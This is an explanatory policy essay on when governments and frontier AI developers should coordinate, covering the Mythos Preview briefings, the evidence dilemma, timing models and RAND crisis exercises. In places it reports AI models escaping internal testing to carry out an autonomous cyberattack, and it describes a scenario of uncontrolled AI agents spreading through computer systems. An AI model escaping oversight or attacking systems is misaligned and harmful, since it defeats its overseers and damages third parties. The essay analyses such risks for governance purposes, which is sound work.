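# When governments and AGI developers should coordinate on development and deployment

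## The question and the stages of AI development

Governments and developers of advanced AI can coordinate at many stages, from planning a model's training run to withdrawing the model. Coordination here means any arrangement from a confidential briefing to state ownership. How much coordination each stage needs became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic and later Google held back models on safety grounds.

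Anthropic faced the choice first. While it was training a model named Claude Mythos Preview, early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic reported in the model's system card (the developer's published account of a model's test results and risks) that it feared the model might damage its internal systems. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff received an early version on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

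Who should a company tell at that point, and when? Software makers can repair the flaws if they learn about them before attackers do. Security agencies can prepare defences, though some also stockpile such flaws for their own hacking. If the company makes a public announcement, everyone learns that such a model is possible, including rivals and hostile states.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that Anthropic told senior US officials about its Mythos model before any outsider received it. In early April, after about six weeks of internal use, Anthropic announced the model and gave a group of companies, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, access for defensive work only. It briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and a House committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic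 held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, telling reporters that "the government has to know about this stuff". Anthropic says that it chose to limit the release itself and that even its voluntary safety policy did not require it to.

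### Terms, developers and public bodies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. People disagree about which systems would qualify, so most rules apply instead to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. RSI may not cause an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of chips or slow experiments could hold it back. Anthropic's warning line is the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed that line, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. By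 November, its chief executive had proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The main developers are:

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Google, which makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, which develops its own frontier models.
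- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok.
- DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

The main public bodies are:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, which in April 2026 still had the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which under Executive Order 14409 sets the threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as "covered".
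- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend US civilian networks.
- The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.
- The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates public AI services there.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in American official names is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general and implies nothing about a system's abilities.

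### From research to withdrawal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six technical steps, from collecting data to monitoring after release, and cautions that they often overlap. Who can use the model at each point matters more to a government. Divided on that basis, a model's life has seven stages: research, training, internal use, testing before release, limited release, general release and withdrawal.

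During research there is no model to test, so a government can learn only how much computing the developer plans to use in the next training run, what abilities it expects, and how it will guard the result. But almost everything can still change, including whether the run takes place. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers notify the government before each frontier run and, later, submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. He expects the burden to be small, since only a few companies attempt such runs, once or twice a year, and they already plan them at length. If the government's review takes longer than that planning, though, expensive chips sit idle.

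Belfield's scheme uses the amount of computing in training as a proxy for danger, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Writing in September 2024, he assumed that more computing in training would continue to drive progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains came increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computing when models are used. To that extent, notice based on the size of a training run will miss some of what makes a model dangerous.

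Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. Developers save copies along the way and test them, so a government with access to the results could learn of a dangerous ability before the run ends and press the developer to stop, remove hazardous material from the data or tighten security. Once training is complete, the government can no longer prevent the model from being created. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves can steal a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, even if nobody ever uses it.

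In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developer intends). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's view that this is a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. But a day's share price is weak evidence about whether the delay lost Anthropic its lead, because that would take months to show.

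Governments have the least information about a model during internal use. After a general release, users, researchers and journalists produce information about it whether or not its developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that internal use produces no such information, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The model may also be more dangerous inside the company than after release, because developers often run versions without the usual refusals and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast regulators' limited view of internal use with the oversight of nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and of drug trials, where companies submit their protocols before testing starts.

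Harm at this stage can reach outsiders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

A government that did know about internal use could still change which staff can use the model, what it can access, and how closely the developer monitors it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that developers should provide information on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and suggest that some of it could go to regulators in private. Delay at this stage slows the developer's own research, because developers use their newest model to help build the next one. Anthropic has accepted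 some of this delay. It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it plans to try a two-week wait before using new models to train their successors, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Testing before release gives a government its best chance to examine a finished model under controlled conditions. The government can then ask for stronger safeguards, a narrower release or no release, but the developer loses sales while it waits. METR regards such tests as probably necessary but not sufficient. They do little to prevent theft, and if they take place after the developer's staff have started using the model, they come too late to prevent misuse by staff or misbehaviour by the model during that period. METR says developers should at least test a model for dangerous abilities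 before using it widely within the company.

In a limited release, the developer gives chosen outsiders access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the programme for Mythos Preview, gave the defenders of widely used software a head start. Google followed in September 2026 and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A government can learn from the first users what the model does in real work, and it can still influence who else gets access. The developer earns some revenue but gives up most of its market while the limits last.

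General release produces plenty of evidence about a model but leaves less room to change it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can still add safeguards or block users, but nobody can recall published weights. Holding back at this point directly costs the developer revenue, a loss Anthropic accepted when it paused the general release of new models until its filters for dangerous requests improved. Johnson's article treats the six weeks as a delay to this release, whereas Amodei applied them to the pre-training of the next model. The difference matters to a government because in the first case a dangerous model already exists.

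Withdrawal is the last stage. By then a government may know exactly what went wrong, and cutting off access stops further misuse by outside customers. But the developer may keep the weights, and others may already have stolen them. At this stage, delay means keeping the model out of service, which burdens the developer and every customer who relied on it.

### Forms of coordination

The weakest form of coordination is informing, in which the developer tells officials what it has and keeps every decision, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Government testing goes further, because officials no longer depend on the company's description. Anthropic also gave that model to government organisations, which examined it for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment, so the company still made the final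 judgement.

In a joint decision, the developer and the state decide together on matters such as who gets access or how fast to proceed. Amodei has called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI jointly. He has also suggested that new legislation could empower CAISSI to decide when a pause in training is warranted, which comes close to licensing, the next form. A licensing rule forbids training or release without government permission. Belfield envisions licensing for both, and compares advance approval of a training run to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

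State ownership or close direction is the strongest form of coordination. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. The US administration has leaned toward voluntary cooperation instead. When six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

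This order of strength is rough, because a test that no company dares to ignore may constrain developers more than a licence that officials grant to everyone.

Strong and weak forms of coordination can also each come early or late. The Mythos Preview briefings were early but light: officials heard about the model before any outside customer had it, and the company still made the decisions. In June 2026 the White House intervened late but heavily, halting the deployment of a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, after its release. *AI #173*, a commentary from that month, called the intervention "our new reality". A licence for training would be early and heavy, while the May briefing for the House committee was late and light. Someone can therefore want governments involved sooner without wanting to give them more power, though the arguments for the two are often made together.

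### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to intervene in a technology's development is older than AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called it the "dilemma of control". A new technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known, and by the time they are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, so change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, similarly argues that a technology's effects become visible only as people deploy it and scale it up, which also makes it hard to control.

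Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, is opaque, spreads across sectors and can set off chains of failures. The dilemma also arises within the life of a single model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came early enough to keep the model away from most staff. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A government that had relied on the review would have acted in time, but without knowing about that behaviour.

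Collingridge's pattern, in which knowledge arrives as a technology spreads, does not fit frontier AI exactly, because much of what there is to know about a frontier model exists inside the company before release. Part of a government's ignorance at that stage comes from a lack of access, and disclosure or testing can reduce that ignorance before the model reaches the public.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct once they learn more, rather than relying on better forecasts. He blamed competition, long lead times and large scale for making mature technologies inflexible. A limited release through the developer's own computers follows his advice fairly well, because the developer can widen or end access as evidence comes in. But nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, so training a dangerous model follows his advice badly unless security is very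 good.

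## Arguments for involving governments early and for waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the AI version of Collingridge's problem. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work emerges slowly. A government that acts on limited evidence may entrench measures that do not help, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur before it acts.

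### The case for acting early

A government can't set up a competent regulator in the week a crisis begins. It has to pass a law, find the money, hire specialists whom AI companies pay far more, and give them time to learn how to test models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give these long lead times as a main reason to start now. They point out that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI's abilities change within months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complained that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act.

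Officials also learn about new AI abilities later than the companies do. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, argue that states will always be dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they control the rate of progress or invest in anticipating it. They point to cars, which took roughly a century of regulation before death rates began to bottom out, and to social media, which went unregulated for over a decade. These comparisons support only part of the argument, because although many people died while regulators caught up with the car, later rules still worked. Early action matters most where acting later would be impossible, for example because thieves would already have a model's weights.

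Delay can also make a race harder to stop. As companies spend more on chips and states come to see AI as decisive for their security, both have more to lose by stopping. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome is to recognise the problem early, build trust over years and then agree on treaties with strict verification. Negotiators who start in the last months of a race have no time for most of these steps.

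Some developers now ask for binding rules themselves. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and for "meaningful action over policy perfection".

### The case for waiting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was wary in 2023 of most early government action. He expected governments to play a crucial part eventually, for instance through standards and monitoring. But he thought people still knew very little about what the decisive situations would look like, and that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules and projects that no longer make sense. He also feared governments would see AI mainly as a competition with other countries and pay too little attention to dangers that all countries share.

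He therefore advised governments to avoid premature steps, including any push to make AI more capable. In the meantime they could train and hire knowledgeable officials, gather intelligence on other countries' AI, fund alignment research and help companies with security.

The argument for waiting because too little is known has weakened the most since then. By 2026 officials could examine a model that found zero-day flaws unaided, and an attack that escaped from a company's own tests. But bad rules are still hard to drop. A computing threshold like Belfield's, once written into law, stays there until legislators amend it, even if it becomes outdated.

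Even the prospect of a rule can have large effects. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. That figure measures patents, not patients' welfare, so it does not show that the change was a mistake. But it suggests that uncertainty about future law can itself do harm, which is a problem both for those who want to wait and for those who want to legislate.

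Early rules may also benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A regulator without its own experts depends on the industry for knowledge, and large companies can afford complicated compliance work that would put a small one out of business. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open letter whose signatories accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". One of them, Dan Hendrycks, added that Anthropic had almost captured the groups meant to hold it accountable. The accusation does not show that any particular rule is bad, since a rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public. Waiting may not solve this problem either, because the companies may be richer and better connected by the time a government acts.

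Karnofsky's worry about competition implies that an alarmed government could make things worse. Officials who become convinced that AGI is close may try to reach it first by spending heavily on development and relaxing safety rules that slow it down. In that case, involving them earlier would start the race sooner.

Another reason to wait is that better AI might make some problems easier to solve. In a 2025 paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They say this would bring new weapons of mass destruction, AI-backed autocracies, races for resources in space and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. If people had a trustworthy superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), they could ask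 it for help with many of these problems, and much of their earlier work might be wasted.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people can leave only some of the problems until a superintelligence can help solve them. Detailed rules for dividing up resources in space could plausibly wait, but preventing a small group from seizing power with AI could not, because that group might control the system that was supposed to help. Critics object that this strategy assumes somebody will build a superintelligence that people can trust, which nobody has yet shown to be possible. If that is in doubt, alignment research cannot wait either, and neither can developing governments' ability to notice when alignment is failing.

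### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock try to get the benefits of waiting without its main danger. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while building the institutions, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well later. Their case rests on five assumptions:

- Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may well arrive within about ten years.
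- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- Because it has military as well as civilian uses, it will eventually need some governance.
- Governments take so long to build capacity that, if they wait for the uncertainty to clear, they may have too little time to prepare.

They reject leaving the matter to the market. Companies have reasons to avoid disasters, but competition pushes them to hurry, and others would bear much of the harm to national security or democracy. They also reject strict precautionary rules, which give little guidance on what to regulate and could drive development to countries with less oversight.

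Instead, they recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, and information-sharing between allied governments. They also recommend that governments write definitions that officials can update without a new law, build the capacity to test models before release, and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights.

Winter and Bullock say that these measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That seems right for whistleblower protection and probably for most reporting. The claim is less clear for testing, because their list includes mandatory government tests before release, which can delay a launch.

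Winter and Bullock also argue that, given the stakes, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. This argument is too broad, because someone who favours a moratorium could use the same reasoning, and Winter and Bullock would not accept it in that case.

A harder problem is deciding when to stop preparing and start regulating. Those who favor preparing first would have governments regulate if and when the need becomes clear, but under the evidence dilemma it may not become clear in time. Preparation helps governments act faster once they decide to regulate, but it does much less to speed up the decision itself. Agreeing beforehand on what would trigger regulation would help with that, because officials would not have to win the whole argument again during a crisis.

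Recent American experience partly tests the proposal. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He thought these measures insufficient, but they had seemed to be all that was possible. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised his earlier advice to begin with transparency and add binding rules once the evidence was in. By his own estimate, powerful AI was one or two years away, which left little time for a second round of legislation. The criticism shows how easily a government can start with undemanding measures and never go further, but it does not refute Radical Optionality, which includes emergency preparation as well as transparency.

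Other researchers have looked for preparations that would be useful in almost any future. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, written for European governments, considers five possible paths for AI, from a plateau to AI that automates its own improvement, and identifies twenty policy options meant to be useful in all of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) starts with the abilities a government must have whichever scenario occurs. If the same abilities prove valuable under different views of the danger, a government could build them before its members agree on how likely a disaster is or how much risk to accept. This result is tentative, but it would remove one common reason for delay.

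Government capacity can still be used badly, because a government that knows exactly how far each company has got can use that knowledge to speed up its own project as well as to slow a dangerous one. Karnofsky's concern about competition therefore applies to preparation too, though less strongly than to a large government AI programme.

### An invented example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the choice depends on a government's chance of acting in time. Suppose a new kind of model has a 0.2 probability of proving dangerous, and the danger would cause 100 units of harm if nobody acted. The expected loss from doing nothing is 20 units.

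Acting now causes a loss of 4, whether or not the danger is real. It only halves the harm, because officials have to guess at the right rule. The expected loss is 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 14.

If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the danger appears. If the danger does appear, the government can act in time with probability *q*. It then pays 4 and, because it knows what it is facing, removes 90 per cent of the harm, for a total loss of 14. With probability 1 − *q* it is too late and suffers the full 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore:

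0.2 × [14*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 20 − 17.2*q*

Waiting is better than acting now if *q* is greater than 6/17.2, or about 0.35. Suppose *q* is only 0.3, but the government can raise it to 0.8 by spending 1 on preparation.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 + 0.2 × 50 | 14 |
| Wait unprepared (*q* = 0.3) | 20 − 17.2 × 0.3 | 14.84 |
| Prepare, then wait (*q* = 0.8) | 1 + 20 − 17.2 × 0.8 | 7.24 |

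Preparation roughly halves the loss, and it would beat acting now even if it raised *q* only to a little above 0.41. But the result also depends on how much harm the early rule prevents. If acting now removed 80 per cent of the harm instead of half, its expected loss would be 8, and waiting unprepared would need a *q* of about 0.70 to match it. Someone who trusts officials to write a decent rule today could therefore accept every other number and still reasonably prefer to act now.

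The example has only one danger and one decision, whereas a real government can act now and correct the rule later. It also leaves out false alarms, rival countries, and companies that lobby or move abroad. It treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10, which understates the case for caution if the loss includes human extinction. The value of *q* is also easy to overestimate, because it should be the chance of acting in time *if the danger appears*, and the danger may be most likely to appear when AI is advancing fastest and officials have the least time.

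### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, treat timing as a question of how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, each sector using it suffers damage proportional to its quality, so a more capable technology does more harm. Only some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology.

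Society starts with a belief μ that N will cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at an average rate λ. As time passes without one, people become more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the economists' numerical example, μ, the estimated probability of an eventual disaster, starts at 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8 per cent.

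A planner who cares about total output, less damages, should switch sector *i* to the new technology when:

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ<sub>i</sub>)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

Here Q<sub>O</sub> and Q<sub>N</sub> are the qualities of the old and new technologies, g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are their growth rates, and α measures how well N suits the sector. The left side is the extra output the sector gains today by switching. On the right, μλ is the current rate at which the planner expects a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the harm from being stuck, which consists of the lost output of the old technology and the continuing damage δ<sub>i</sub> from the new one, both discounted at the rate ρ.

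As μ falls and the new technology improves, the condition holds in more and more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. The best path is therefore gradual, typically slow at first and faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the numerical example, the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and half of the sectors using N would be stuck. Full adoption takes about 40 years if N grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

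When the potential damages are large, a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it makes a short delay matter less because more of the benefits lie in the distant future. If the damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though some delay is still worthwhile.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge to set them. A cruder measure is to ban the technology temporarily in the sectors where it could do the most harm and let companies in other sectors choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation, provided companies bear less than the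 full damage. This supports selective early rules, which a government could set knowing little more than which uses are the most dangerous.

The conclusions depend heavily on how people learn about the danger. In the model, they learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people learn from real use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Each assumption fits parts of frontier AI. Testers can discover an AI system's hacking ability before any customer has it, but its effects on schools or jobs become apparent only after many people use it.

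There are further reasons not to read the 40 or 60 years as a forecast or a target. The model describes how a technology spreads through the economy, so it leaves out the stages at which a developer trains an AI system, uses it internally or has the weights stolen. It also leaves out rival countries. The mathematics works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4 per cent in the example, and an intelligence explosion would break that condition.

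### Crisis exercises

Economic models also leave out how officials and executives behave under pressure. RAND, an American policy research organisation, studies this in its "Day After AGI" series of exercises. RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises and specific incidents, because AGI's effects may be very large but nobody can predict what form they will take. Girven, who works on the series, says its goal is to improve preparedness rather than to predict events.

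An exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants. In the first scenarios, most of them play senior members of the US National Security Council 12 to 18 months in the future. They hear a briefing on an AI crisis and discuss what to recommend to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to make another recommendation.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government does not know who is behind it. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

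The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government cannot easily do both, so the players thought it very important to identify the attacker quickly. OpenAI admitted within days that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack, but a government cannot count on every developer to know when its models are responsible, or to admit it.

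Players did find steps worth taking regardless of who was to blame, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also thought that the United States had no adequate plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and that private companies had much of the expertise it would need. Winter and Bullock want governments to fill gaps like these early.

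*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a second scenario, Two Moonshots, which bears on the fear that alarmed states will race. Players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Early involvement thus led to no single policy, and much depended on what players already believed about the race.

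These exercises are better for exposing gaps than for predicting decisions. Of the 50 participants in *Robot Insurgency*, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario begins with an attack that nobody has prevented, so it was likely to make preparation look valuable. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) continued RAND's series on a larger scale, running ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

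Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues run, covers many years instead of two weeks. They draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn stands for two years. Every turn, each team chooses two policy actions and divides its AI research effort among possible advances, without knowing what the others will do. Teams can also act in secret.

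In most of the games, governments reacted too slowly. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or approaching radically transformative AI, the game's most advanced level. The game's measure of global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Government teams sometimes took firm steps on safety early on, then moved on to other goals.

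In the games, negotiations near the end of a race usually failed to satisfy both states. In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one of them usually cheated. Companies talked a great deal about safety, but no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. The better outcomes tended to come from coordination between states, or from a decision to pause before AI became radically transformative.

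The games are weak evidence about how often these outcomes would occur in reality. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative, so the governments' slowness is partly a product of the rules. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote up the results, and they completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Real companies have since behaved somewhat better than the players. Anthropic and Google have both held back models on safety grounds, though those models were less advanced than the ones players refused to delay. The failure of late agreements is perhaps more informative, since the rules did not force players to cheat.

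### The dispute over whether it is too late

By late 2026 some longtime advocates of early government action had begun to think the time for it had passed. In September VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, still insisted that it was not too late, but complained that the White House, Congress and the companies had made "no serious effort" to control AI. The argument grew much sharper in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

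Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, took METR's findings as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away unless someone slowed its development. He argued that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to 12 months. He thought most non-technical work on AI safety was unlikely to produce benefits that soon. He recommended persuading the companies to slow down without government involvement, or lobbying California for a law or executive order. He would turn to Congress and the president only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

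Hashim, writing in the newsletter Transformer on 20 November, called it a mistake to give up on policy. He admitted that prospects for federal legislation within a few months looked grim, but two bills were in preparation and a growing number of members of Congress wanted to ban RSI. He considered the executive branch fast but too "capricious" to rely on. Like Jurkovic, he saw the best hope in the states, above all California, where the governor-elect had promised to start work on new safety proposals in January. Hashim and Jurkovic differ mainly over how much effort to put into Congress before a disaster.

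If people gave up on laws and treaties, they would have to persuade the companies to slow down voluntarily. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, called this "a terrible plan". Anthropic's behaviour that month gives some support to each side. It delayed its next training run, but Amodei rejected a suggestion from some employees that it stop training better models regardless of what its competitors did.

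The forecaster Nate Silver predicted, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would very rapidly widen the range of policies politicians would consider, but he doubted that the people in the White House knew what they were doing. Such an incident might make a government willing to act, but it would not provide the trained staff and plans that RAND's players found missing.

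People also disagree about how much a policy would have to achieve to count as timely. On 1 December, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland believes making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a California law passed in early 2027 could arrive in time and still fall well short, because it would not slow Chinese developers.

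## Proposals for a government-led AGI project

In a centralised project, one or more governments would lead or closely direct a single AGI effort in place of competing private ones, whereas laws and tests leave companies in charge of development. Officials would take part from the research stage, so they would not depend on a company to tell them what it was building.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

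Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known prediction of a government-led AGI project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it was wise.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to work with AGI developers in something like the way the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than have the military seize their laboratories. The leading developers would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their work in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

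He compared the likely change of mood to the early weeks of Covid-19, when officials went from dismissing the danger to shutting down the country within a month. For AI, he expected the change around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that could hack critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies might also trigger it.

Aschenbrenner's main argument for the project is security. He doubts that any private company could withstand full-scale Chinese espionage without government vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres. He also thinks it absurd to let a chief executive command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He expects an intelligence explosion to move too fast for ordinary regulation. For example, someone might have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay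 a training run by three months while intelligence reports suggest China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, only that it would do better than competing start-ups.

He argues that if the project is coming anyway, it should start early. A government that starts a couple of years before the intelligence explosion has time to improve security, brief its officials and turn several companies into one working laboratory. If it starts at the very end, thieves will already have the weights. But this argument depends on the project being inevitable. If it isn't, campaigning for an early project makes a project more likely, so its supporters first have to show that it would be good.

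### From the commission's proposal to late 2026

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. The top one was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

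The commission proposed giving the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, according to the text quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, an online discussion of the report. Despite the Manhattan Project name, it did not propose a state laboratory. The companies would have kept their own laboratories and gained the government as a very large customer. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, described broad support in both parties for beating China and little interest in regulation. This is close to what Karnofsky had feared from early government involvement.

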